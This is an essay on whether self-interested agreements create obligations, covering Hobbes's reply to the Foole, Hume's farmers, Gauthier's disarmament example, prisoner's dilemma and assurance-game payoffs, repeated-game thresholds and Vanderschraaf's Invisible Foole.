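# Whether self-interested agreements bind: Hobbes's Foole, Gauthier's contractarianism and AI safety pacts between states

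## What separates an obligation to keep an agreement from an incentive to keep it?

People, companies and governments make many agreements only because each side expects to gain. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agreement creates an obligation or only gives each side an incentive, which lasts as long as keeping the agreement benefits that side. This old dispute bears on any treaty between rival powers, including proposed pacts to limit dangerous work on artificial intelligence.

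In *Morality and Advantage*, David Gauthier (1967) described two nations, A and B, in an arms race. Each sees that a full-scale war would ruin both, so they sign a pact to disarm, which is better for each than the race. But when A has to scrap particular weapons, it does better to hide them if it can do so without B finding out, because A gains from B's disarmament and not from its own. B is in the same position. Neither nation regrets the pact, but each lacks a self-interested reason to do its own part.

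### Three senses of "bind"

The question of whether the pact binds A means different things to different parties. A forecaster wants to know whether A will comply. An adviser to A's government wants to know whether it is rational for A to comply, meaning whether compliance best serves A's own ends. B wants to know whether A owes it compliance, so that a breach would wrong B and not merely disappoint it.

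A person can have an obligation to keep an agreement but no incentive to keep it. Suppose a roofer takes a neighbour's money in advance and promises to replace the worn felt under her tiles, where she will never look. A stranger offers him double for the same day. He takes the stranger's job and tells the neighbour that her felt is new. He still owed her the work, even though skipping it served his ends.

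In another version of the story, the neighbour tells the roofer that he can keep the money and need not lay the felt, so he owes her nothing. Doing the job would still pay him handsomely, because a builder who lives opposite has large contracts to award and judges roofers by whether they turn up. The roofer oversleeps and misses the job. Compliance was rational, but he was not obliged to comply and did not.

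In a last version, the neighbour has released him from the agreement, no builder is watching and the stranger's money is still on offer. He replaces the felt anyway, because on Saturdays he does whatever he wrote in his diary on Monday. A forecaster who knew about the diary would have predicted this correctly, though the man acted from neither duty nor interest.

The roofer owes the neighbour a directed duty, meaning one owed to a particular party whom a breach would wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), this makes promises peculiar among moral duties, since everyone owes everyone else the duty not to harm, but a promisor owes performance only to the promisee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose 1955 article the entry quotes, thought that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over what the promisor does in that one matter. This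 explains why the neighbour could release the roofer from his duty. She could not have removed his incentive, because the builder's contracts stay attractive whatever she says. If the builder moved away, the roofer would lose that incentive but still have his duty to the neighbour. We can therefore tell an obligation from an incentive by asking who can cancel it and whether it lapses when the payoffs change.

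### Why breaking wins

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, model A's temptation as a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the case of an agreement, each party chooses whether to keep it or break it. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

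| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A breaks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does not know whether B will keep the agreement. If B keeps it, A gets 2 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A therefore gets one unit more by breaking it whatever B does, and does not have to guess B's character or intentions. B reasons the same way, so both break the agreement and get 1 each, when they would each have got 2 if both had kept it.

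Each party has a reason to make the agreement because mutual keeping gives it 2, while having no working agreement gives it 1. But no party ever chooses between 2 and 1. When the time comes to perform, a party chooses between 2 for keeping and 3 for breaking if the other party keeps the agreement, or between 0 for keeping and 1 for breaking if the other party breaks it. The reason for signing is a good one, but it is not a reason to perform.

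The parties need not be selfish for this to happen. The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, which can stand for anything a party cares about, such as the safety of its citizens or the spread of its religion. But the payoffs must include everything the party cares about. A government that counted breaking its word as a loss of more than one unit would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

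The argument also assumes that neither side can respond to the other's choice. If B can see that A has kept its weapons, B will keep its own, and A gets 1 instead of 3. A's real choice is then between 2 for disarming and 1 for keeping its weapons, so it is prudent to disarm. If B cannot see, A loses nothing by breaking the agreement. Gauthier therefore concludes that prudent nations will "adhere openly and violate secretly."

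A narrower pact, covering only the weapons each can inspect, may leave both worse off than a wider one they both kept. In the table, the other side's compliance is worth 2 units to each party (the difference between 3 and 1, or between 2 and 0), while its own compliance lowers its payoff by 1. Each would therefore gain if both gave up their hidden weapons as well, but neither has a prudential reason to give up its own. Gauthier concluded that each nation should want violations to be detectable, including its own. Where they can arrange that, self-interest will be enough to make them comply, though he allowed that they may not always be able to.

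Some shaky agreements are instead assurance games, also known as stag hunts. In these, the two highest payoffs are swapped, so that mutual keeping is worth 3 and breaking alone is worth 2.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A breaks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best to keep if B keeps, and to break if B breaks. The agreement can still fail, but only if one party doubts that the other will keep it. If A thinks B will keep with probability *p*, keeping is worth 3*p* to A on average, and breaking is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping is better when *p* is above one half. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters get 4 each if they catch a stag together, and either can get 3 by hunting hare alone, so a hunter must be more than three-quarters sure of his partner before the stag is the better choice. Reassurance can therefore save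 an agreement in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where a party that is certain the other will keep still does better by breaking. So it matters a good deal which of the two games a given pair of states is playing, and the states themselves may not know.

### When one side performs first

So far both parties have acted at once. Many agreements require one side to go first and trust the other to follow, and Hobbes calls such an agreement a covenant. *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), gives the classic example. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, and neither has any kindness for the other. The one whose corn ripens tomorrow expects no help in return if he helps today, so he stays at home. The next day his neighbour does the same,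 and both lose their harvests.

Working backwards from the second day with the payoffs above shows why. If the first farmer has helped, the second already has his corn in and gets 2 by returning the favour or 3 by staying at home, so he stays at home and the first gets 0. If the first farmer has not helped, the second gets 0 by helping and 1 by not helping, so he does not help and the first gets 1. The first farmer prefers 1 to 0, so he never starts. Taking turns therefore does not remove the dilemma, although it would remove the difficulty in an assurance game, where a second mover who has received help wants to return it and the first, knowing this, can safely begin.

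Hume's remedy was the promise. People notice that they would all do better if they could give each other security, so they adopt a form of words, and anyone who uses it and then fails to perform faces "the penalty of never being trusted again." The second farmer now has to weigh one extra unit today against the loss of help at every later harvest. Hume concluded that "interest is the first obligation to the performance of promises," and added that a moral sentiment joins it afterwards and becomes a new obligation. In the terms used here, his first obligation is an incentive. His account is plausible enough as a history of how a feeling of duty could develop around an incentive, but it does not settle whether someone who has the feeling still has any reason to act on it once the interest has gone.

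A party's interest in keeping an agreement can disappear in at least two ways. First, when both parties know that a dealing is their last, neither has any future trust to lose. They can then expect a breach at the end, which removes the reason to keep the agreement in the dealing before it, and so on back to the start. Second, a party may be able to breach in secret. Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, points out that Hobbes and Hume both rely on the loss of future dealings to keep people honest, and imagines a covenant-breaker who keeps his good name by concealing his breaches. Loss of trust cannot deter someone whom nobody suspects, at least not directly.

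### The compliance problem

The compliance problem is to show why someone who had reason to make an agreement has reason to keep it when they would gain more by breaking it. It is hardest for contractarianism, the view that moral norms or political authority get their force from an agreement among self-interested parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians try not to assume that the parties already want to behave morally, because they aim to show that morality would be rational for people who do not. Someone who agreed under coercion also has little reason to comply once the coercion ends, so contractarians such as Gauthier want the parties to start bargaining from a position that nobody has reached by force.

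Contractualism is a different theory from contractarianism, despite the similar name. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject. The parties want to justify themselves to each other for its own sake, whereas contractarians expect people to offer justifications as a means of getting others to cooperate. A contractualist can therefore tell the nation with the hidden weapons that B could reasonably reject a principle that allows secret breach whenever breach is to a nation's advantage. This is a good answer to a government that cares what it can justify to its rival. But the contractarian set out to persuade a government that does not care, and the answer gives that government no reason it would recognise.

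Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people in a state of nature, with no common power to enforce their agreements, would live in constant fear of each other, and that self-interest should lead them to set up a sovereign. He also answered an imaginary objector, the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him.

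Gauthier concluded from the disarmament example that everyone does better if all are moral than if all are merely prudent, yet each person does better by being prudent, whatever the rest do. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he tried to solve this problem by arguing that rational agents would become constrained maximizers, who keep fair and beneficial agreements with those they expect to do the same.

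This problem is more acute between states, because they have no sovereign above them. Inside a country, courts and police can often punish a breach enough to outweigh the gain from it. Without such a power, Hobbes held in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither side has yet performed, since words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people fear some coercive power. States can also hide weapons more easily than a farmer can hide an idle day, and a state that keeps an agreement alone may lose far more than a harvest. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses disarmament in a Hobbesian state of nature as his example of a dilemma in which a lone cheat does more than free ride. If he stays armed while the others disarm, he can subjugate them, and they end up worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

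Governments often have to deliberate in public before they act, so their intentions may be easier to read than an individual's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point, but also raises the question of why anyone should expect a visible intention to last once a state would gain by dropping it. A rival can correctly read a state's sincere plan to disarm this year and still not know what that state will do after the inspectors leave.

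## What does Hobbes's Foole claim, and does Hobbes refute him?

Hobbes tried to show that someone who has made a covenant always does better by keeping it. His reply to the Foole gives most people a good reason to keep most of their covenants. It gives a weaker reason to someone who can break a covenant in secret, and no reason to someone who gains so much by the breach that he never needs anyone's trust again, as in the Foole's own example of a man who gains a kingdom.

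### The Foole's objection

Hobbes's laws of nature are rules of reason that forbid a person to destroy his own life or give up the means of preserving it. Chapter 15 of *Leviathan* ("Of Other Laws of Nature" in the Standard Ebooks edition) begins with the third law, "that men perform their covenants made." Without this law, Hobbes writes, covenants are empty words and people remain in the condition of war, each with a right to everything. He defines injustice as not performing a covenant, and counts whatever is not unjust as just.

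Hobbes also thinks that nobody can act unjustly until there is a government, because suspicion voids covenants in the state of nature. Covenants become valid only when some power can make the punishment for a breach outweigh what the breaker hopes to gain.

The Foole is named after the fool in the psalm who says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole says in his heart, "and sometimes also with his tongue," that there is no such thing as justice. He grants that people make and break covenants, and that a breach may be called injustice, but he asks whether injustice might sometimes agree with the reason that tells every man to seek his own good. He argues that each man is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, and so may do whatever he thinks will serve them. He concludes that it is not against reason to keep or break a covenant as suits him.

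The Foole thinks injustice is most clearly reasonable when the prize would let a man ignore other people's power as well as their reproaches. He asks whether it would be against reason to take a kingdom by unjust violence if the taker could come to no harm. Some people who condemn every other breach of faith have excused one that won a kingdom. The pagans believed that Jupiter deposed his father Saturn, and still looked to Jupiter to avenge injustice. The English jurist Edward Coke wrote that if the rightful heir to the crown has been condemned for treason, the crown still passes to him and the condemnation lapses at that instant. The Foole concludes that an heir who kills the reigning king, even his own father, may be acting unjustly but is not acting against reason.

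Hobbes calls this reasoning specious and false, yet he agrees with much of it. Later in the same chapter he writes that the object of every voluntary act is the agent's own good. He therefore has to show that the Foole has misjudged his own interest, since he cannot answer that the Foole ought to care about his victims, or about justice for its own sake. Hobbes's account of society depends on this argument. As Zenzinger points out in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Hobbes wanted to explain society as the product of a contract between rational people, and if rational people do not keep contracts, they will not make them.

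### Hobbes's reply

Hobbes limits the question to cases where one party has already performed, or where there is a power to make him perform. He excludes mutual promises where neither side has any security that the other will perform, since those are not covenants. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, takes either condition to settle what the other side will do, so the Foole cannot say that he broke the covenant to protect himself. The Foole is in the position of Hume's second farmer, who has already harvested his own corn when he decides whether to help his neighbour.

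Vanderschraaf explains that the Hobbes scholar Gregory Kavka distinguished between offensive and defensive violations. A party that breaks a covenant because it expects the other to break it commits a defensive violation, which Hobbes allows. The Foole wants to defend offensive violations, which take advantage of someone who is keeping the covenant.

Hobbes's argument against him runs as follows.

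1. If an act foreseeably tends to a man's destruction, it is unreasonable, even if some accident that he could not have expected turns it to his benefit.
2. In a condition of war, no one can hope to save himself from destruction by his own strength or wit, without confederates.
3. Someone who breaks a covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to break it, can enter or stay in a confederation only through the error of its other members.
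4. No one can reasonably count on such errors as the means of his security.
5. A covenant-breaker should therefore expect the others to shut him out, and to perish.

Breaking a covenant is thus against reason, because it is against the breaker's own preservation.

Because Hobbes judges a decision by its foreseeable results, pointing to cheats who died rich does not refute him. A man who bets his house on one number at roulette decides badly even if he wins. The Foole has to find a breach from which a well-informed person could have expected to profit.

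Hobbes's example is a defence pact, in which each member expects the same protection as the rest. Members would understandably refuse to shelter someone who had betrayed such a pact, but they might not turn away a good fighter just because he once failed to deliver a cow he had promised. To cover every covenant, Hobbes has to assume that people treat a breach in one kind of dealing as evidence of what the breaker will do in others, which they do often but not always.

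Hobbes gives two separate reasons against rebellion. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to win, "but rather the contrary," and if he does win, he teaches others to take the throne from him in the same way. The second reason is a good one because it applies even to a man who no longer needs anybody's trust. An heir who kills his father to become king has shown his own heir what to do. But this only makes the throne less secure, and a reign that may end in another murder could still look better to him than no reign. Hobbes published Leviathan two years after Parliament's side had executed Charles I and taken power in England. His readers knew that a rebellion could succeed, though they might well have doubted that anyone could have predicted that success.

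In the chapter, Hobbes also answers those who would break a covenant to get into heaven. He thinks keeping covenants is the only imaginable way to get there. He adds that people have no natural knowledge of what happens after death, and still less of any reward for breaking a covenant.

### Which Foole is he answering?

In his argument about confederates, Hobbes moves from breaking a covenant to declaring that one thinks it reasonable to break it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* contains the obvious objection that breaking a rule is not the same as announcing the breach. A careful cheat announces nothing, and his confederates keep him because they don't know he has cheated.

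Hoekstra (1997), in *Hobbes and the Foole*, argued that Hobbes was not trying to answer the careful cheat. He separated a Silent Foole, who only thinks that injustice can be reasonable, from an Explicit Foole, who says so. A Flagrant Foole breaks covenants so openly that everyone can tell what he thinks. Someone who tells his allies that he will betray them whenever it benefits him is plainly a fool, since he ruins himself in the name of his own advantage. Hobbes's argument against such a person is sound, but this reading defends the argument by conceding most of what was in dispute. According to Robson, Hoekstra holds that Hobbes would have us follow self-interest where it really does diverge from keeping a covenant, which is a position the Silent Foole could accept.

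Peter Hayes answered Hoekstra that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one." The passage gives him some support, since the Foole speaks first in his heart and only sometimes aloud. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, also makes this point against Hoekstra but draws a different conclusion. She takes *insipiens*, the word Hobbes used in the Latin *Leviathan*, to mean a madman rather than a loudmouth. Medieval illustrators of the psalm often drew this figure as Antichrist or a tyrant king, and she thinks Hobbes had in mind a rebel who destroys himself and his people. Her reading explains why so much of the passage is about thrones, but it gives no argument against a sane man with a good chance of success.

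Robson distinguishes overt from covert Fooles, and short-term from long-term ones. He concentrates on covert Fooles because announcing a policy of breach can only make it less prudent, so an argument that refutes the covert Foole also refutes the overt one. However, he concedes that a short-term Foole can act prudently. His example is a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract undetected and would spend the money on something that matters greatly to him at the end of his life. This leaves Hobbes to defend the narrower claim that adopting a long-term policy of secret breach is imprudent.

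Whatever Hobbes intended, this is the version that matters for most agreements, because people and governments that mean to cheat rarely say so in advance.

### Low risks, large gains

Robson quotes what he considers the most compelling objection to the reply, Kavka's argument that right reason favours the breach if the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough and the gain is large enough. Hobbes would say that nobody may count on other people's errors, but someone who can't predict when others will err may still know how often they do. A bookkeeper who knows that her firm checks one account in five hundred can estimate her risk quite well without knowing which account it will check next. Hobbes told us to judge an act by what the agent could foresee, and she could foresee that she would probably get away with cheating.

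Lecture notes for the University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433* describe a more modest reading, on which Hobbes's reply concerns a person's expected good. A reputation for keeping covenants gives a person more reason to keep them, but Hobbes's argument does not require that keeping a covenant be beneficial every time. This is closer to what a sensible adviser would say, and it makes the answer to the Foole depend on the odds and the size of the possible gain.

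Kavka himself defended Hobbes by looking at rules instead of single acts. Lechner, in *On Silviya Lechner*, reports that Kavka attributed rule egoism to Hobbes. A rule egoist asks which general rules it would serve him best to follow, and then follows them even when a particular breach seems to be in his interest. The main reason to do so is that people who are tempted judge their chances badly. Suppose a man gains 1 unit from a breach and loses 10 if he is discovered, so that a breach is worthwhile only if the risk of discovery is below 10 per cent. If he thinks the risk is 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, he expects to gain half a unit from each breach but loses one unit on average. He would do better never to cheat, even though he would miss some chances that really were safe.

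Kavka considered a rule that allows cheating only at what he called platinum opportunities, where the gains are vast and the cheat is nearly certain to get away with it. He admitted that people might expect to gain more from such a rule than from strict honesty, but thought it probably not worth following. His reasons were that platinum opportunities are rare, people deceive themselves about having found one, and someone who waits for one loses the satisfaction of being genuinely moral. This is reasonable advice for a shopkeeper, but it is weaker for the heir in the Foole's example, who needs only one such opportunity in his life and may have good evidence that he has found it.

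Carlsmith (2018), in *Joseph Carlsmith in Prometheus Journal*, considers two traditional readings of the reply, that Hobbes defends keeping agreements case by case and that he defends committing oneself to a rule. He argues that both fail for empirical reasons. Lovett (2019) offers a related reading in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*. He thinks the reply makes sense as an incompletely worked-out claim that it can be prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later, much as a man does when he gives his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking. Gauthier, whom Zenzinger quotes, thought Hobbes needed to say that performing can be rational if a person benefits from being disposed to perform, even when the performance itself does not benefit him. "But this he never says," Gauthier wrote.

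Jean Hampton raised a different difficulty, that Hobbes's reply may prove too much. A handout from Pomona College reproduces her example, in which Alice agrees to give Bill a horse and Bill agrees to give her a cow afterwards. If Hobbes is right, it is rational for Bill to hand over the cow once he has the horse. Alice knows that Bill is rational, so she can safely go first. Hampton asks whether Hobbes must then admit that people in the state of nature cooperate peacefully and often complete their contracts. If they do, they hardly need a sovereign. Zenzinger sees the same difficulty in that Hobbes's people must be irrational enough to fall into a war and need a ruler to end it, yet rational enough to agree on appointing one.

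Hobbes could say that Alice is never quite sure that Bill reasons well. That would explain why she wants a sovereign, but it would also support the Foole's argument, since poor reasoners are easier to deceive. States have no sovereign above them, so they would benefit if Hampton's consequence were true.

*Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises both Kavka's and Hampton's reconstructions but still defends Hobbes's conclusion that keeping covenants is rational. According to *Reason and Justice (2023)*, commentators contradict each other because Hobbes never resolved a tension between what John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable. Roughly, a rational person pursues his own ends well, and a reasonable person abides by fair terms if others do. Hobbes wants to show that the Foole is unreasonable, but he can only charge him with being irrational.

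### How much the future has to matter

Hobbes and Kavka disagree partly about quantities, which a repeated game can be used to work out. Suppose the two parties from the earlier prisoner's dilemma make the same covenant repeatedly without knowing which time will be the last. In each round, a party gets T = 3 for breaking the covenant alone, R = 2 if both keep it and P = 1 if both break it. Each party gives the next round a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which reflects how likely another round is and how much the party cares about it. Each keeps the covenant until the other breaks it, and then both break it in every later round.

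A party that always keeps gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − *w*). A party that breaks now gets T at once and P in each later round, or T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Keeping is therefore at least as good when

R/(1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this is 1/2. The table shows how it changes as the payoff for breaking alone grows and the other payoffs stay the same. The last column gives the number of covenants the parties would have to expect, counting the present one, if *w* is only the chance of another round.

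| Prize for breaking alone (T) | Lowest weight at which keeping pays | Expected number of covenants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 |

Vanderschraaf states the same condition in terms of the expected number of covenants. He considers this the most natural reading of Hobbes and calls it the folk-theorem interpretation, after a group of game theory results about which outcomes self-interested players can sustain in games with no fixed end.

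Repetition also changes the kind of game the parties are in. Suppose *w* is 0.9 and each party chooses between keeping the agreement as long as the other does and breaking it every time. Adding up the weighted rounds gives these totals, with A's first.

| | B keeps while A keeps | B always breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps while B keeps | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| A always breaks | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is an assurance game. A does best to keep the agreement if B is willing to keep it (20 against 12), and to break it if B will break it anyway (10 against 9). Keeping is the better choice for A if the probability that B is willing to keep is greater than one-ninth. If the future matters this much, Hobbes can reply that the Foole should have counted the payoffs from all the harvests instead of just one.

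So far we have assumed that the other party always notices a breach. Suppose instead that it notices only with probability *d*, and otherwise carries on as before. Breaking now gains T − R, which is 1. If the other party notices, the breaker loses R − P, which is also 1, in every later round, and at a weight of 0.9 those losses add up to 9. Keeping pays when 9*d* is at least 1, so *d* must be at least about 0.11. This helps Hobbes a good deal, because the Foole cannot defend an ordinary breach by saying that he will probably get away with it. If the chance of losing a long and profitable partnership is greater than one in nine, the expected loss outweighs the gain.

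If the prize is 30, the breaker gains 28 and can still lose at most 9, so even certain detection would not deter him at that weight. At a weight of 0.99, the later losses add up to 99, and a detection chance of about 0.28 would be enough to deter him. Kavka's objection is therefore correct, but it applies to fewer breaches than one might expect.

Seizing a kingdom is a harder case for Hobbes than any of these. The calculations depend on the breaker being worse off in every later round because others stop cooperating with him. The Foole's usurper does not need their cooperation. If he gets at least R in each later round whatever they do, he does better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it at every value of *w*. If he gets more than R, the more he cares about the future, the more reason he has to seize the throne.

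Hobbes can still say that the attempt will probably fail. Suppose that a throne is worth 10 a round, keeping the covenant is worth 2, and a failed rebel dies and gets nothing. Rebelling then has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above one in five. Hobbes might refuse to weigh the risk of death against the benefits of a throne, since the law of nature forbids whatever tends to destroy one's life. But the Foole had supposed that no harm could come to the usurper, so this objection does not apply. Hobbes's real answer is that nobody is ever in that position, because he thought people were roughly equal and even a clever or strong man needs confederates. This answer no longer works if someone gains a decisive lead, meaning that he no longer has to fear the others or rely on them.

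### What the others have to know

As Vanderschraaf explains, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, the repeated game shows only that keeping covenants can be consistent with prudence, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that prudence always requires it. The game has other equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone, and in one of them everybody always breaks covenants. If the Foole lives among people who do this and a newcomer happens to perform first, the Foole does best to take what he can. He also does best to cheat if his neighbours keep every covenant no matter how others treat them. Hobbes assumes that people will reward those who keep covenants and punish those who break them, but he gives no argument for this.

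Hobbes makes the weaker claim when he asks whether it is against reason to perform and answers that "it is not against reason." The repeated game can support that claim. But by the end of the reply he concludes that reason forbids the breach, and that conclusion requires further facts about how other people behave.

If people never forgave a breach, mistakes would also eventually make everyone guilty, and nobody would perform for anyone. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a milder policy, under which someone who breaks an agreement regains his standing by performing a set number of times afterwards. Sugden proved that a community can sustain this policy if its members care enough about the future, and argued that such norms are likely to evolve. Vanderschraaf thinks it would partly repair Hobbes's argument.

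However, Hobbes denies in *Leviathan* that we may break a covenant with someone because he habitually breaks his own. If the man's faults are enough to release us from the covenant, Hobbes says, they should have been enough to stop us from making it. Hobbes's punishment is therefore best understood as refusing to make new covenants with a known breaker, since it cannot consist of making them and then cheating him.

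In either case people need to know who has broken covenants. Gaylord and D'Andria built a computer model in which agents met at random and swapped lists of those who had cheated. Agents who cooperated only with the innocent did better over time than the cheats. But every agent in the model told the truth about who had cheated. When Vanderschraaf let the cheats add their innocent victims to the lists, the cheats did better than the honest agents, who began to punish innocent agents. He concludes that gossip alone may not be enough. Communities need institutions that make a person's record common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. For example, lenders can refuse credit to bad debtors because credit bureaus keep records that all lenders trust.

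Some common knowledge can stop people from keeping covenants. Kavka and Skyrms asked what happens if everyone knows that nobody will live to take part in, say, a million covenants, and everyone knows that the others know this. The argument from a known last dealing then applies, and nobody performs even in the first covenant. If people are rational but do not share this knowledge of an upper limit, the argument does not apply. Vanderschraaf judges Hobbes's reply inconclusive because it depends on what members of a society know about each other.

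### The Invisible Foole

Even a community with excellent records can punish only those it identifies. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd in Lydia who finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes the throne. Vanderschraaf gives the Foole this ring and adds the power to look like somebody else. His Invisible Foole makes a covenant under another man's face, takes the benefit and vanishes. The community then punishes the man he impersonated. Real cheats use masks and stolen credit card numbers, and Vanderschraaf regards the ring as a limit they can approach quite closely.

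Plato answered that injustice corrupts the soul. This would not persuade the Invisible Foole, who cares only about goods such as money and labour, so Vanderschraaf looks for an answer that appeals to those goods.

Vanderschraaf suggests that the ring may one day be lost or stop working. Suppose that the community forgives people who break covenants without a ring once they have made amends, but never forgives anyone it discovers has used one. The Invisible Foole then does better to keep his covenants if the chance of discovery in each period is high enough and people expect their dealings to continue. Vanderschraaf recalls the Melians' warning to the Athenians that a city that abuses its power may suffer terribly when it loses that power.

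Vanderschraaf's other answer is that even if the ring never fails, the community can punish the Invisible Foole without knowing who he is. Each time someone is the victim of a breach, there is some chance that he loses patience and stops keeping covenants with anyone. Those who deal with him may then do the same, until nobody can make a covenant, including the Foole. The probability *d* in the earlier calculation can represent this, since the Foole loses his partners whether they have found him out or stopped trusting everybody. In a large community the collapse would probably take a long time to reach him, so it would deter him only if he gave the future a high weight.

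Vanderschraaf does not claim that either answer is decisive. The Invisible Foole has no reason to assume in advance that the people he meets will be so unforgiving, and a few historical cases of fallen tyrants are weak evidence that they will. An answer that relies on general collapse also works better in a small society. With millions of covenants, one more secret breach may not noticeably affect how much people trust each other.

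### Guilt and suspicion

Robson looks for harms that a covert Foole would suffer even if nobody caught him, such as guilt. He cites an experimental study by Chang and colleagues which found that people often cooperate because they expect to feel guilty if they don't, even when acting selfishly would serve them better. A person who has never broken a covenant would feel the most guilt at the first breach. Each later breach would add less, but the total would keep growing. If the first breach would hurt enough, it is never prudent to commit it, so a prudent person never reaches the easier ones.

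Some people do become numb to guilt. Robson answers that they then break more covenants and so are more likely to be caught. If each breach carries a 2 per cent chance of discovery, someone who commits fifty has about a 64 per cent chance of being discovered at least once. But Robson admits that practice may also make a Foole better at hiding, and that a person who already feels guilty about other things may hardly notice one more breach. So he argues instead that nobody can know beforehand how badly a life of cheating will affect them, and that a prudent person would take that risk seriously.

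Breaking covenants also harms a man by making him suspicious. If he finds them easy to break, he will start to wonder how many of his friends and partners are breaking theirs with him. Each success gives him more evidence that others could be doing the same, and he may end up unable to trust anyone. In Robson's view, he has then lost much of what made leaving the state of nature worthwhile, even though nobody has expelled him from society.

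Robson considers the objection that in a thoroughly dishonest society the Foole might need to cheat first to protect himself. He replies that if other people are much like the Foole, his own decision to keep covenants is evidence that they will keep theirs. This reply helps only on a disputed view of rational choice, which says a person should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, even if the act does not cause that outcome. The argument from suspicion is more persuasive without this addition, because it assumes only that an ordinary person would be unhappy to find he could trust nobody. A Foole who feels no guilt and never trusted anyone would not have these reasons to avoid cheating.

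## Does Hobbes's covenant-breaker wrong anyone, or only harm himself?

A prisoner of war promises his captor a ransom, and the captor lets him go home to raise it. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says the freed man is obliged to pay, even though he promised out of fear and no government has authority over them both. If he keeps the money, Hobbes's reply to the Foole shows at most that he was imprudent, because people may not trust him again, and not that he wronged the captor.

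### Injury and damage

Everyone's right in the state of nature is a liberty, meaning that nothing obliges a person to hold back from anything. To lay down a right is to give up the liberty of hindering somebody else. The other person gains no new liberty, since he already had a right to everything, but the man who gave up the right must now stand out of his way. Hobbes calls that man "obliged, or bound," and says it is his duty not to undo his own voluntary act. If he does, he commits an injury, which Hobbes compares to the absurdity of a scholar who contradicts what he maintained at the start of a debate.

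A scholar who contradicts himself need not wrong anyone, so this comparison does not show whom a breach of covenant wrongs. Hobbes addresses that in chapter 15 (Standard Ebooks text) with the example of a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger. The servant doesn't do it, and the damage falls on the stranger, who goes without the money. But the servant had covenanted to obey the master, so the injury is to the master, who may have lost nothing. A breach therefore wrongs the person with whom the covenant was made, even if the loss falls on someone else.

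The person whom a breach would injure can also prevent the injury by releasing the other party. Hobbes calls this forgiveness and describes it as returning the right in which the obligation consisted. The captor could forgive the ransom, just as the neighbour could let the roofer off laying the felt. Hobbes's obligation therefore looks like a directed duty.

Hobbes also distinguishes between just actions and just men. A just man takes all the care he can that his actions are just, and one lapse from passion or mistake does not make him unjust. Someone who does the right thing only from fear is guiltless in his actions but remains unjust, because "his will is not framed by the justice, but by the apparent benefit." Hobbes thinks actions get the "relish of justice" from a rare gallantness of courage, which makes a man scorn to owe his contentment to fraud or a broken promise. A freed prisoner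 who pays because the captor has friends nearby is guiltless but may not be just.

Other passages support the view that the covenant-breaker only harms himself. Hobbes writes that the bonds of words get their strength "from Feare of some evill consequence upon the rupture." He also says that the laws of nature, including the law that people keep their covenants, are only theorems about what preserves us, and are properly called laws only if we take them as God's commands.

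### Obligation as prudence

On the prudential reading, these last passages are the whole of Hobbes's theory. Your obligation to keep covenants means only that you want to stay alive and keeping them helps you do so. Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, quotes Thomas Nagel's 1959 conclusion that genuine moral obligation "plays no part in Leviathan at all." On Nagel's reading, Hobbes held that people can act voluntarily only for their own good. Nagel argued that a requirement that could never conflict with self-interest is not a moral obligation.

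This reading fits the reply to the Foole, where Hobbes argues only from the breaker's own preservation, but it does not explain why the servant injures his master. If the servant's only fault is imprudence, he has failed only himself. The reading also does not explain how a master can release a servant from his obligation. A doctor can't free a patient from needing medicine by telling him not to take it, and a master could not free a servant from a requirement of prudence that way either.

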